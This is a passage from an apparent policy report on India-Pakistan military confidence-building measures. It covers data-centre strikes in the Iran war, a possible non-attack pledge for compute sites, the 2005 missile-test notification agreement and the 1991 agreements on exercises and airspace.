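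The evidence on Tehran is thinner. Moffet and Travers wrote in *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* that American and Israeli forces bombed at least two data centres there on 5 March. SMEX, a digital rights group, cites civil society reports that gave a similar account and linked one of the two to the IRGC. On 11 March a missile hit a building belonging to the state-owned Bank Sepah. Iran International's *Missile hit Sepah Bank digital security center in Tehran* (2026) reported that the attack destroyed the building, and The Jerusalem Post, citing the same outlet, added that the bank was processing military salaries at the time. But Reuters' *Iran threatens to target banks linked to US, Israel* (2026) called it an administrative building, and Iran's foreign minister called it a bank branch full of employees. The United States had earlier sanctioned the bank for financing Iran's defence ministry, according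 to FDD (2026), a Washington think tank.

On 6 April a strike destroyed servers and decades of research data at Sharif University of Technology in Tehran, according to a statement by the university's president (2026). Staff at its AI centre had spent two years training Persian-language models. A student who worked there told Hearst that the centre had no military connection (*How Iran's universities became a target of US-Israeli attacks*). But a student newsletter reported that the damaged parts of the campus included drone research (The Boston Globe, *Iranians condemn strike on a top university*, 2026). Neither the United States nor Israel claimed the strike, though Israel had said it would attack alleged military infrastructure inside Iranian academic institutions (The New Arab, *Iran top university struck as US-Israeli war cripples healthcare system*, 2026).

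Iran also threatened a data centre to deter attacks on its own infrastructure. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), an IRGC general published a video on 3 April with satellite images of Stargate, a huge AI campus under construction in Abu Dhabi, and threatened to strike it if the United States bombed Iranian power plants and desalination works.

### When a data centre becomes a lawful target

The law of armed conflict prohibits attacks on civilian objects, meaning all objects that are not military objectives. Under Article 52 of Additional Protocol I, an object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying or disabling it would offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

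Whether a commercial data centre counts as a military objective depends mostly on its present and planned use. According to Just Security, a contract between its owner and an army is not enough, because the particular site has to serve the military. A centre that processes intelligence or runs targeting software would easily pass the first part of the test, but one that holds personnel files for park rangers would not. A centre that trained a model before the war and has no further military role also fails. The distinction matters because the same building may train a model one year and run it for an army the next.

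If there is real doubt about a site's use, the attacker must presume that it is civilian. The IRGC's stated reason therefore counts against it, because an attacker has to establish what a building does before bombing it and may not bomb it to find out.

Lawyers disagree most about buildings that serve civilians and soldiers at once. The United States and Israel hold that military use makes the whole building a military objective, so an attacker need not count the civilian servers inside as collateral damage. The International Committee of the Red Cross holds that the attacker must count them and call off the strike if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military gain. Just Security sets out both views but reaches no verdict on the Gulf strikes, because outsiders don't know whether these centres did military work. It also notes that contractors must normally keep American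 military data inside the United States or on American bases, which makes it less likely that the centres held any.

Moffet and Travers are less cautious. They think the Iranian strikes were probably war crimes, and that bombing a mixed data centre may be indiscriminate even when an army uses it, because a bomb cannot hit only particular servers. They rely partly on guidance written for cyberattacks, where an attacker may have a more precise tool. That guidance does not imply that a bomb is unlawful whenever no such tool exists, and their argument fails altogether on the American and Israeli view of mixed buildings.

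Inconvenience does not count as harm in this weighing. If an outage kept a family in Dubai from seeing its bank balance for a day, that would count only if it led to something physical, such as hunger or missed medical care. It is also unsettled whether data is an "object", so the legal status of permanently losing customers' records is unclear.

Among the regional rivals, Israel, Iran, India and Pakistan are not parties to Additional Protocol I, while both Koreas, Argentina, Brazil and China are. The protocol would not automatically govern a war between China and India, because a party owes its duties to a non-party only if the non-party accepts and applies the same rules. These gaps matter less than they might because, as Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law's *Definition of military objectives* explains, customary law contains much the same definition of military objectives and binds every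 state.

Article 56 gives nuclear power stations extra protection but does not mention data centres. Data centres have only the ordinary protection of civilian buildings, which they lose when an army starts using them. A non-attack promise could replace case-by-case judgements about military use with a flat ban on attacks, as the 1988 agreement did for nuclear sites.

### Do the reasons for the 1988 promise carry over?

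A damaged reactor can spread radiation over the attacker's own territory, which is probably the strongest reason for India and Pakistan to leave each other's reactors alone, with or without a treaty. This reason does not apply to data centres, because an attack on one would destroy servers and cut off customers without endangering the attacker's population.

An attack on a data centre can cause harm across borders. Abuwasel found that many of the businesses exposed in March had no meaningful presence in the Middle East and were exposed only because their cloud provider had routed work through the region. But this harm falls on third parties. With formal trade suspended, few Pakistanis can depend on a server in Mumbai, so neither India nor Pakistan would hurt itself much by attacking the other's data centres.

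Civilian dependence is a better ground for protection. Hospitals, water systems and government offices increasingly rely on cloud computing, and SMEX warns that outages could cause medical errors and missed surgery. The documented effects in the Gulf were milder, mostly failed payments and apps, and most customers recovered by using backups in other countries. A poorer country, or one that requires sensitive data to stay within its borders, might not recover so well. Gulf governments impose such rules for some public-sector data, and a backup in the same region can be destroyed in the same war.

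Another reason to cover compute sites is the danger of hitting something nuclear by mistake. Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) are the people and systems through which a state warns, directs and restrains its nuclear forces. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, note that the Pentagon's plan to connect all its forces includes integrating NC3. Kahn reports that the same Pentagon network runs on commercial infrastructure that also serves banks. There is no public evidence that India or Pakistan has mixed its systems in this way, but if either did, an attack on a cloud provider could look like an attempt to blind its nuclear forces. This would be the nearest equivalent to the radiation argument, since the attacker would again be endangering itself.

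The harder problem is that each side would give up more by promising to spare data centres than by promising to spare power reactors. A reactor does little for an army in a war that lasts days, so a rival gives up almost nothing by agreeing not to attack it. A data centre that sorts drone footage or selects targets is useful to an army immediately, which gives the enemy a reason to attack it. *Data centres are the new target in modern warfare during Iran war* (Desmarais, 2026) quotes Vincent Boulanin of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, who expects such attacks to continue because data centres are a building block of national AI capability.

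How much a state gives up by promising not to attack a compute site depends on what the site does. If a military copies its files to several centres, its rival gains little by destroying one and so gives up little by promising to spare it. Large clusters of AI chips are scarcer and harder to replace, so an attack on one could bring a bigger advantage. Rivals would therefore find it easier to agree not to attack ordinary cloud services than the sites that matter most for advanced AI.

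Exchanging lists of compute sites every January would still signal intent, because the signal doesn't depend on what the lists contain. A missing list would also be just as easy to notice.

### What would count as a compute site

The 1988 agreement could name its sites by type, such as reactors and enrichment plants. Data centres differ mostly in size and equipment, so an agreement would need a threshold. The threshold could be based on electricity, AI chips or total computing power.

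The United States once used the last of these measures. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set a reporting threshold for computing clusters at a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second for training AI. A common chip, Nvidia's H100, provides a basis for comparing the three measures. It performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second at 16-bit precision (using 16 binary digits for each value) and needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling.

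| Possible threshold | Rough equivalent in H100 chips | What it would bring in | What it would miss or confuse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 megawatts of electrical capacity | 71,000 | Very large data centres of every kind | Brings in bitcoin mines; misses smaller AI clusters |
| 10,000 AI chips | 10,000, drawing 14 megawatts | Mid-sized and large AI clusters | Misses ordinary cloud sites; needs an agreed list of chips |
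| 10²⁰ operations per second | 100,000 at 16-bit precision, or 50,000 at 8-bit | Only the largest AI clusters | The answer depends on the precision chosen |

Electricity use is the easiest to check from outside. A site that draws 100 megawatts needs a substation and a lot of cooling equipment, which are visible in satellite images. Fujimoto and Benz point out that nuclear verification has depended on physical measurements like these. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, inspectors measured neutrons to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same. But an electricity meter at the fence would not show whether the building contained AI chips or bitcoin-mining hardware.

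Chips do more computing per unit of electricity each year. A threshold fixed in megawatts would therefore leave out increasingly powerful clusters over time, while one fixed in operations per second would cover more and more ordinary sites.

A small cluster can train an advanced model if given enough time. Training takes C / (N × p × u) seconds, where C is the total number of operations, N the number of chips, p the peak speed of each and u the fraction of that speed achieved in practice. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A cluster of 7,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of peak speed would perform that many in about 41 days. It would draw about 10 megawatts, a tenth of the first threshold in the table.

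The threshold should depend on why the sites are being protected. If the aim is to spare civilians, it should be based on how many people depend on a building, not on AI chips. Any threshold based on advanced AI would almost certainly have excluded Bank Sepah's building, and probably Sharif's computing centre, so a rule for AI clusters could leave out much of what was hit in the war.

### Unequal lists and foreign owners

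India has far more to list than Pakistan. By late 2025 its data centres had about 1.5 gigawatts of capacity, and a government programme was offering subsidised access to about 38,000 AI chips, spread over many providers. In February 2026 the information technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced that 20,000 more would follow. Pakistan's best-known commitment is the 2,000 megawatts of electricity that its finance ministry set aside in May 2025 for bitcoin mining and AI data centres, but this is a plan for using surplus power and does not mean that the sites exist. Its working data centres are mostly much smaller ones that telecoms companies and banks run for their own use.

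India's 58,000 subsidised chips would fall short of the American threshold even if all were as fast as an H100 and stood in one building. They would then perform about 5.8 × 10¹⁹ operations per second and draw about 81 megawatts. A threshold designed for the United States would probably leave both countries with nearly empty lists for now. A threshold of 10 megawatts would give India a long list and Pakistan a short one. If the test were electricity alone, future bitcoin mines could make Pakistan's list considerably longer.

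The imbalance gives Pakistan a reason to refuse. It turned down India's offers to protect cities and economic targets partly because it thought them one-sided, and the same objection would apply here. Iran's strikes in the Gulf show why a weaker state might want to keep the option of such attacks. According to RUSI, the strikes fitted an Iranian effort to restore deterrence by hurting stronger enemies and their partners where they were exposed. Pakistani planners could likewise see India's data centres as expensive, visible targets whose loss would embarrass the Indian government without killing many people.

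A wider bargain might be fairer. Iran's threat against Stargate was, in effect, an offer to spare a data centre if the United States spared power stations and desalination works. India and Pakistan could similarly agree to protect data centres in return for protecting something Pakistan values more, perhaps dams or parts of its electricity grid. This would be much more ambitious than the 1988 agreement, and it would revive the arguments that caused India's earlier offers to fail.

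Foreign ownership may also affect how likely a site is to be attacked. As of late 2025, Amazon, Microsoft and Google all had cloud regions in India and none in Pakistan. In October 2025 Google announced a plan to spend $15 billion over five years on a gigawatt-scale AI hub at Visakhapatnam, on India's east coast. A Pakistani strike on an American company's building would risk a quarrel with the United States, so these sites may already have some protection. But American ownership was part of the reason Iran targeted AWS, and a state already at odds with the United States may see it as a reason to strike.

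The host government may not know what a foreign company's data centre is used for. An Indian official who signed a declaration about a Google data centre, for example, would be relying largely on what Google said. Cloud providers do not publish client lists, and they can move work between buildings and countries with little interruption. RUSI finds that most states do not know in detail which critical services depend on which sites.

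Some of the most important computing work may also take place in a third country. The Israeli military reportedly stored intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft servers in the Netherlands until Microsoft cut off the unit responsible in 2025. The sites Iran attacked were in the UAE and Bahrain, so an agreement between Iran and Israel would not have protected them if, like the 1988 text, it covered only the parties' own territory. A pledge of this kind between India and Pakistan would also not protect chips that a Pakistani agency rented in the Gulf.

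A cyberattack can put a data centre out of action without a missile. The day before the strike on Bank Sepah, an apparent cyberattack had disrupted its services. In 2024 Ukrainian hackers destroyed data in a centre linked to the Russian military, according to Georgia Tech. A pledge that covered only bombs would still allow this cheaper and more deniable method. But a ban on cyberattacks is hard to police, because the victim may not know who did it, and spying on a computer looks much like preparing to sabotage it. A broad ban could also make things worse for sites outside the pledge by removing an option milder than bombing. Just Security notes that, on one reading of the law, an attacker should choose a cyber operation over a bomb where it would achieve the same result with less harm to civilians. An agreement should therefore ban cyberattacks on listed sites only.

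Power and cooling raise a similar problem. Chillers and generators usually stand in the open, and knocking out some of the chillers can take a whole site offline, as Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace has pointed out. An attacker could also hit a substation several kilometres away. If the promise left out this equipment, either side could disable a listed site without attacking the site itself. If it covered everything the site depended on, it would extend to much of the national grid, which both militaries would want to keep as a target. Covering equipment that serves only the site seems a workable compromise, although it would leave the site exposed to a general blackout.

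### The argument for leaving sites vulnerable

Some people think the largest compute sites should stay vulnerable to attack. The best-known argument for this is in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, former CEO of Google; and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI.

"Superintelligence Strategy" starts from the possibility of superintelligence, meaning AI that is much better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. The first state to build it might be able to overpower every other state, or might lose control of it. Either outcome would endanger rival states, so they would have good reason to stop the project before it succeeded. They could begin with spying and covert cyberattacks, then attack power supplies or the data centres themselves. If every government expects this response, none should gain by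 racing for dominance. The paper calls the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, and Fujimoto and Benz treat it as a prominent example of arms control for military AI.

The argument depends on rivals being able to attack the sites. A universal non-attack promise would remove that threat if governments believed it. However, the paper also recommends building large data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people, a concern that supporters of such a promise share.

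Critics doubt that governments could tell when to act. Jason Ross Arnold argued in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that reliably observing a rival's progress is harder than the three proponents allow. This is a serious weakness because a government would have to strike first, based on an estimate, whereas nuclear powers threaten to respond to an attack that everyone can see. A wrong estimate could start a war over an ordinary data centre. Vulnerability to attack also encourages states to bury or disperse their sites, which makes their progress harder to estimate.

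The Gulf strikes support both sides of this dispute. They confirmed that cheap drones can shut down expensive computing for months. But most AWS customers kept operating from other sites, so stopping a determined government might require hitting many sites in several countries. A large training run would be harder to move than a bank's records, because it needs thousands of scarce chips working closely together. The threat of sabotage could therefore plausibly delay a bid for dominance, though it is much less certain that it could prevent one.

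This is only a weak objection to a pledge between India and Pakistan. Neither is close to building the most advanced systems, and neither could use its present chips to dominate the other in the way the paper describes. An Indian promise not to attack a Pakistani data centre would not weaken any deterrent against the United States or China, which would remain free to act as they do now.

India and China are a different case, because China does build advanced AI. India would give up whatever small power it has to sabotage a Chinese project. China would give up the option of attacking a gigawatt site that an American company runs in India, which Chinese leaders might come to see as part of an American bid for dominance. The two countries could exclude sites above a certain size from the promise. That would fit the reasoning in *Superintelligence Strategy* but leave the most valuable buildings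 unprotected.

### What a pledge might look like

Most published calls to protect data centres do not propose a treaty. SMEX wants governments to treat data centres as unlawful targets and keep military work out of them. The president of Sharif University of Technology asked other universities to support norms that protect civilian and educational sites. James Shires of Virtual Routes, a British think tank, told Desmarais that the two ways to reduce the threat were better air defences and agreements not to attack data centres, but he thought such agreements unlikely when the opponent was willing to attack critical infrastructure. No text like the 1988 agreement is publicly known to exist for data centres.

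The following text is purely an illustration, which no government has signed or proposed. It assumes two neighbours with modest computing capacity.

A non-attack promise could bar each party from carrying out, supporting or encouraging any action, including a cyber operation, if it intends or can foresee that the action will destroy, damage or disable a listed data centre on the other's territory. A party could list any data centre that can draw 10 megawatts or more and does no work for the armed forces or intelligence services of any state. The promise would also cover cooling plant, generators and substations that serve only a listed site. The parties would have to exchange lists every 1 January and report within 30 days any site that no longer qualifies. A party that believes a listed site is doing military work would have to inform the other's foreign ministry and continue to treat the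 site as protected for 14 days.

An entry on the list, for an invented site, might read:

| Item | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Site | A-3 |
| Position | 15°20′ N, 68°40′ E (in reality, a point in the Arabian Sea) |
| Maximum electrical draw | 24 megawatts |
| Owner and operator | Foreign cloud company; domestic telecoms company |
| Equipment serving only this site | One substation and 12 diesel generators |
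| Military or intelligence work | None |

The first clause goes further than the 1988 wording, which bans only actions "aimed at" a protected site. Because it includes foreseeable damage, it would also cover a missile fired at a barracks next door. That would put some nearby military targets off limits, so each side would have an incentive to put barracks beside its data centres. The parties might need to exclude from protection any site within a certain distance of a base.

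Keeping military work out of the protected sites is the biggest change from the 1988 agreement between India and Pakistan, which covered civilian and military sites alike. Each army would give up less by making the promise, because it would not have to spare a building that was helping the other to fight. The exclusion also fits the existing legal duty to take feasible steps to keep civilians away from the effects of attacks. South Korea has shown that separation is possible, at least for some systems, by building a dedicated data centre for its defence ministry. When North Korea attacked the centre in 2017, civilian services were unaffected.

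But the other side could not easily check a declaration of "none". Satellite images can confirm that a site has a substation and roughly how much power it draws, but not what software it runs. The fifth clause is meant to keep a suspicion from leading straight to an air strike. In a war as short as the four days of fighting in May 2025, though, a listed site would remain protected until the end, even if the accusation was true. A general who suspected that the enemy was running its targeting from a listed building would find that very hard to accept, and would probably press for a shorter delay or none.

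## Advance notice of missile tests and military exercises

Warning a rival before a missile test restricts an army much less than agreeing to spare a target in wartime. India and Pakistan promised each other such warnings in a 2005 agreement on ballistic missiles. Two 1991 agreements deal similarly with military exercises and military aircraft.

### The 2005 agreement, article by article

The Indian and Pakistani foreign secretaries signed the missile agreement in Islamabad on 3 October 2005. It set a deadline for the advance notice of missile tests that their governments had promised at Lahore in 1999. The signed copy, reproduced in the Indian Ministry of External Affairs' *Agreement between the Republic of India and the Islamic Republic of Pakistan*, has 11 short articles and a form at the back.

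Article 1 covers flight tests of "any land or sea launched, surface-to-surface ballistic missile", whatever its range. Under Article 2, the testing country must notify the other at least three days before the start of a five-day launch window. Article 3 also requires it to issue the usual public warnings (NOTAMs for aircraft and NAVAREA warnings for ships). Under Article 4, the private notice goes through the foreign ministries and the high commissions, the embassies Commonwealth countries keep in each other's capitals.

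Articles 5 and 6 restrict where the missile may fly. The launch site must be at least 40 km from the international boundary and the Line of Control, and the planned impact area at least 75 km. The planned trajectory may not cross either line or come within 40 km of it, measured horizontally.

Some accounts give 70 km for the impact area, including Arms Control Today's *India, Pakistan Sign Missile Notification Pact* and the text in the Stimson Center's *Agreement Between India And Pakistan On Pre-Notification Of Flight Testing* (2012). The Stimson copy has blanks where the date and signatures should be, so it is probably a draft. Arms Control Today reported that haggling over the final wording had delayed the signing, and the figure may have changed then.

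The extra distance for the impact area gives some protection against a missile that flies too far. In the simplified physics used earlier for the Islamabad to Delhi flight, range grows with the square of the missile's speed at engine cutoff, so a missile meant to fly 700 km would overshoot by about 75 km if it was going 5 per cent too fast at that point. A bigger error could take it over the border without breaching the agreement, which restricts only where the tester plans for the missile to go.

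Article 7 makes the notices confidential. Article 8 calls for consultations at least once a year to review how the agreement is working and consider amendments. The agreement therefore has its own review mechanism, at least on paper, contrary to the Stimson Center memo's finding that none of the nuclear agreements does. There is no public sign that the yearly reviews continued once the expert talks stopped after 2012.

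The agreement took effect on signature (Article 9). It renews automatically every five years unless either party decides otherwise (Article 10), and either may withdraw on six months' written notice (Article 11). The latest renewal was on 3 October 2025, less than five months after the fighting. It probably helped that renewal required no action from either government.

### An imaginary test

Suppose Pakistan wants to fire a ballistic missile from its coast into the Arabian Sea on 11 March 2027. Bad weather or a technical fault could delay the launch, so Pakistan chooses a window of 10 to 14 March. Its foreign ministry must notify India by 7 March, three days before the window opens. If the missile hasn't been launched when the window closes, Pakistan has to send a new notice and wait another three days.

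The form has only two sentences. Pakistan would use the first to state that it will test a land- or sea-launched surface-to-surface ballistic missile between two given dates, and the second to declare that the launch site, impact area and trajectory conform to Articles 5 and 6. India would not learn the missile's type or range, where it will take off and land, or the hour of the launch.

Indian officers could work out some of this from the public warnings. NOTAMs give a danger area and the times to avoid it, but they need not give the reason, as *Mitigating Miscalculation* (Alberque, Pomper and colleagues, 2026) notes in its study of launch notices around the world. An officer with both documents would know that a ballistic missile was coming and roughly where in the sea it would land.

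Alberque and colleagues worry that a country could hide a surprise attack among several missile tests in one window. The text does not rule out multiple launches, because Article 2 refers to "flight tests" in the plural, although the form mentions only one. The distance limits reduce the danger, because a missile heading across the boundary is not the test that Pakistan described, and India can treat it accordingly.

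Three days' notice should also give diplomats enough time to get the message to radar crews. In 1995 Russian officers mistook a Norwegian research rocket for an attack by American submarine-launched missiles. Norway had told Russia about the launch in advance, but nobody had passed the warning on to the radar crews.

### What the agreement leaves out

The agreement does not cover cruise missiles, surface-to-air missiles or anything launched from an aircraft. An official at Pakistan's embassy in Washington told Arms Control Today that these exclusions reflected "mutual reservations" and that the agreement was a feasible first commitment that the two countries hoped to build on.

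The dates suggest what some of those reservations were. India's Ministry of External Affairs told parliament that experts reached an understanding on the agreement at talks in New Delhi on 5–6 August 2005. Pakistan tested its first cruise missile on 11 August. Dawn reported that India tested two air defence missiles on the day of the signing. Each government could therefore continue a programme it cared about without telling the other when it would hold tests.

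Leaving surface-to-air missiles out of the notice requirement made some sense. They are built to hit aircraft, so a test is unlikely to look like the start of a nuclear attack, and armies fire them often enough that the notices would pile up. The case for leaving out cruise missiles is weaker. Because they fly low, a radar crew that spots one near the border will probably see it late and have very little time to decide what it is. A test deep inside a country may never appear on its rival's radar, in which case there is no false alarm to prevent.

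India and Pakistan rely on cruise missiles much more than they did in 2005. Pakistan's Army Rocket Force Command tested one, the Fatah-IV, on 6 October 2026, according to *Pakistan's growing strategic capabilities* (Rizvi, 2026). The agreement did not require Pakistan to tell India beforehand. It also did not apply to the BrahMos cruise missile that India accidentally fired into Pakistan in 2022.

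It is unclear whether the agreement covers some other weapons. The text never defines "ballistic missile", so it may not cover a glide vehicle, which manoeuvres towards its target after a rocket carries it up. Alberque and colleagues think the agreement excludes missiles fired from a submerged submarine, presumably because the submarine is not on the surface. That reading is strained, since the text expressly covers sea launches, but a government could use it to avoid giving notice.

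Even when the agreement clearly applies, the notification form is out of date because it has no space for the number of warheads. In March 2024, India tested its long-range Agni-5 with several warheads that could each be aimed at a different target, according to *Indian Missile Capable of Firing Multiple Warheads* (Kuramitsu, 2024).

### How well the two sides have complied

India and Pakistan were already notifying each other of missile tests before 2005, and complaining about the notices. In March 2003, Pakistan's foreign office accused India of testing a Prithvi missile without warning, a day after Pakistan had given notice of its own test. India had informed Pakistan about an Agni test that January, according to Dawn. The Lahore memorandum set no deadline or format for notices, so each government could largely decide what counted as one.

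Pakistan's complaint about the Agni-5 test of 11 March 2024 was narrower. Its foreign ministry spokesperson, Mumtaz Zahra Baloch, acknowledged that India had given advance notice but said it had not followed the three-day timeline in Article 2, according to The Week's *Pakistan urges India to comply with stipulated timeline of flight testing* (2024). Yousaf (2024), in *Pakistan accuses India of violating accord with Agni-5 test*, described this as a failure to comply fully. If the window opened on the day of the test, the notice was due by 8 March. The notices are confidential, so outsiders can't check when it arrived. Even by Pakistan's account, it knew about the test beforehand, which is most of the agreement's purpose.

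There may have been worse lapses that were not made public. Between 2022 and 2025, Alberque and colleagues interviewed senior officials in both capitals, and each side complained that the other had failed to give notice of some launches, including tests of intercontinental and submarine-launched missiles. They call compliance patchy, which seems fair, but they also count the BrahMos accident against the agreement, even though it never covered that missile.

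It is unclear whether the notices continued after May 2025. India kept testing missiles, firing a Prithvi II and an Agni I in July 2025 and an Agni-5 in August (Rajkumar, 2025, *India flexes missile muscles with AGNI V IRBM launch*). When a journalist raised the August test at a briefing two days later, Pakistan's Foreign Ministry spokesperson called India's long-range missiles a growing threat but did not say whether India had given notice (Pakistan Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025, *Transcript of the Press Briefing by the Spokesperson*). Pakistan had complained publicly about a late notice the year before, so it would probably have complained about a missing one. The spokesperson's silence is only weak evidence that India gave notice, and neither government appears to have confirmed it.

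### Exercises and troop movements

Alberque and colleagues trace both 1991 agreements to the Brasstacks exercise, in which India deployed more than 500,000 troops, and to large troop manoeuvres during the 1990 Kashmir crisis.

The agreement on exercises sets its thresholds by force size. Near the international border, a land exercise counts as major if it involves at least a corps, meaning two or more divisions and tens of thousands of soldiers. Near the Line of Control, a single division is enough. Larger exercises require earlier notice.

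| Exercise | Minimum notice |
| --- | --- |
| Major air exercise | 15 days |
| Division-level exercise, or six or more large warships entering the other's exclusive economic zone | 30 days |
| Corps-level exercise | 60 days |
| Anything larger than a corps | 90 days |

Neither army may hold a division-sized exercise within 5 km of the border, and the main force in a major exercise must not point towards the other country. If a government moves a division or more to within 150 km of the border to deal with unrest at home, it should give two days' notice where it can.

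Article 10 of the same agreement requires warships and submarines to keep at least three nautical miles (5.5 km) apart in international waters. On 15 September 2026 an Indian and a Pakistani ship collided in the northern Arabian Sea. No casualties or major damage were reported, according to Open Magazine's *Why a 1991 India-Pakistan pact is back in focus* (2026). India summoned Pakistan's senior diplomat in New Delhi to protest, according to AsiaOne's *India protests to Pakistan over collision of naval ships at sea* (2026). Pakistan summoned India's senior diplomat in Islamabad to protest in turn, according to The New Indian Express' *Pakistan lodges counter-protest after India summons its envoy* (2026).

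*India-Pakistan Navy Ship Collision Sparks Alarm over Unintended Escalation* (Hussain, 2026) gives both countries' accounts of the collision, which are hard to reconcile. Pakistan had been holding a naval exercise since 1 September in its exclusive economic zone, which extends up to 200 nautical miles from its coast. It accused an Indian destroyer of repeatedly trying to enter the exercise area and then turning dangerously towards a Pakistani ship. India said its warship was on routine surveillance when a Pakistani vessel approached it at high speed. Neither side released video or tracking data.

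Each government accused the other of breaking the 1991 agreement. But ships that collide are both inside the three-mile limit, so the rule can't be used to decide who was at fault. Ahmad Saeed, a retired Pakistani vice admiral, told Hussain that Article 10 sets a distance but has no rules on manoeuvring and no procedure for investigating an incident. The American–Soviet agreement of 1972 on incidents at sea, which India and Pakistan promised at Lahore to imitate, has a list of banned behaviour, special signals for ships in danger and a yearly meeting between the navies.

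Advance notice would not have helped much in this case. Pakistan was exercising in its own zone, so the agreement probably did not require it to give notice, and India evidently knew where the exercise was.

### Aircraft near the border

The other 1991 agreement, *Agreement between India and Pakistan on Prevention of Air Space Violations*, limits how close each type of military aircraft may fly to the border. Combat aircraft, defined to include reconnaissance planes, jet trainers and armed helicopters, must stay at least 10 km from the other country's airspace. Those flying from eight named bases near the border, such as Amritsar and Lahore, may come as close as 5 km. Unarmed transport planes and helicopters may come as close as 1,000 metres, or closer on a rescue or survey flight if the other air force has received details of the route, height and timing.

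Each side must also give notice of air exercises and "any special air activity" close to the border, even if the aircraft will stay within the limits. The agreement doesn't specify how many days' notice to give. If a plane strays across by mistake, its air force must investigate promptly and report the result to the other air force through diplomats.

These rules failed on 10 August 1999, a few weeks after the Kargil war, when an Indian fighter shot down a Pakistani Atlantique naval patrol plane and killed all 16 people on board. Indian radar had picked up the plane at 10:51, and its track touched the border three minutes later, according to CAPSS (2026), a New Delhi think tank on air power. CAPSS found that the plane came inside the 10 km limit at least twice. Pakistan called it an unarmed training flight, but a patrol plane is most naturally classed as a reconnaissance aircraft, so the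 limit probably applied.

Nothing in the agreement allows either side to shoot down a plane for coming too close. In an emergency, it calls for the two sides to contact each other as quickly as possible, using the telephone line between their army headquarters.

### Whether drones are covered

Neither of the 1991 agreements mentions drones, and the 2005 agreement covers only ballistic missiles. The airspace agreement could still cover some drones, because it applies to "military aircraft", counts reconnaissance planes as combat aircraft, and doesn't require a pilot on board. A large surveillance drone such as India's Heron does the same work as a crewed reconnaissance plane, so it would be odd if the 10 km limit applied to only one of them.

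Loitering munitions are harder to classify. India's Harop flies like an aircraft but destroys itself on its target like a missile, and the 1991 negotiators did not have such weapons in mind. The duty to give notice of "special air activity" seems the most promising basis for covering drones, since it does not depend on the type of aircraft. A large drone exercise near the border would easily qualify.

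India and Pakistan have not publicly agreed on any of this. In *Legal Implications of India's Military UAV Operations over Pakistan*, a brief for the Islamabad Policy Research Institute, Sohail (2025) argued that Indian drones broke international law by flying over Lahore, Rawalpindi and Karachi in May 2025. Sohail relied on the Chicago Convention of 1944, the main treaty on civil aviation, which also bars state aircraft and pilotless aircraft from entering another country's airspace without permission. Sohail was looking for rules that India had broken but never cited the 1991 agreement. That may have been an oversight, but it gives little reason to think that people in Islamabad see the agreement as a rule about drones.

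### Launch notices between other states

In Moscow on 31 May 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the first agreement devoted to launch notices. It covers only intercontinental and submarine-launched ballistic missiles, and Nuclear Risk Reduction Centres in the two capitals handle the messages. The Hague Code of Conduct of 2002, a voluntary arrangement with about 150 members, extends the practice to other ballistic missiles and to space rockets. India belongs to it, but Pakistan and China do not.

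| | United States–Soviet Union, 1988 | India–Pakistan, 2005 | Hague Code, 2002 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minimum notice | 24 hours | Three days | Not fixed |
| Launch window | Four days | Five days | Chosen by the launching state |
| Launch area given | Yes | No | Yes |
| Where the missile is going | Impact area, with coordinates | Only that it conforms to the limits | Planned direction |
| Missile type given | No | No | General class |
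| Distance from the rival's border | No limit | 40 km and 75 km | No limit |

India and Pakistan give each other more notice than the superpowers did but much less information. A country that knows exactly where a missile will land can send ships and aircraft to record how well it performs, which is harder to do if the notice gives only dates. China has cited such intelligence gathering as a reason not to sign a launch-notice agreement with the United States.

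The 1988 agreement has outlasted most other arms control agreements between the two countries. Russia says it kept sending notices after February 2023, when it stopped implementing New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals. In November 2024 it notified the United States before firing an Oreshnik ballistic missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. The notice did not help Ukraine, but it was a signal to Washington that the missile was not the start of a nuclear war. A companion agreement from 1989, which requires each side to give 14 days' notice of one major heavy-bomber exercise a year, also remains in force.

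More ambitious schemes failed. In 2000 the United States and Russia agreed to set up a centre in Moscow where 16 Americans and 19 Russians would share data from their countries' early-warning systems around the clock. A further agreement that year would have required reports after each launch as well as before. The plans stalled over American missile defence and disputes about money, liability and tax, and the centre never opened. Alberque and colleagues conclude that modest, clearly defined agreements last better than broad and intrusive ones. The record supports this, although the dispute over missile defence might have stopped a smaller scheme too.

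Unlike Pakistan, China gives India no notice of missile launches, either directly or through the Hague Code. It did warn several countries, including the United States, before firing an intercontinental missile over the Pacific in 2024.

### What makes an event easy to notify

Ballistic missile tests suit advance-notice agreements unusually well. Each test is a single event with a clear beginning and end, so the two sides seldom argue about whether it happened. The engineers know the likely date well in advance, and a ministry can pass it on without revealing much about the missile. The other side can see the launch, or at least hear about it, because governments usually announce successful tests. It therefore soon finds out if a notice is missing, without inspections.

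Visibility also matters because a notice is useful only if the rival would otherwise have detected the event and worried about it. Cruise missile tests are therefore a worse fit for advance notice, even though engineers schedule them in the same way. They are harder to detect, so a government could skip the notice and reasonably hope that its rival would never know.

A large army exercise has less clear limits than a missile test, because troops assemble over weeks and the exercise can turn into a deployment. The 1991 agreement handles this by counting divisions, which are big enough to see from space, and by starting the notice period when units first leave their bases. If an exercise is unusual only because of the AI software the troops are using, there is nothing comparable to count.

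Advance notice is harder still for warships on patrol and drones on the border. They are out every day, often on orders that change by the hour, so a ministry giving three days' notice of each movement would be wrong much of the time. A minimum distance is more practical, but the collision in September showed that it needs rules about who gives way.

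## Notices and declarations about military AI

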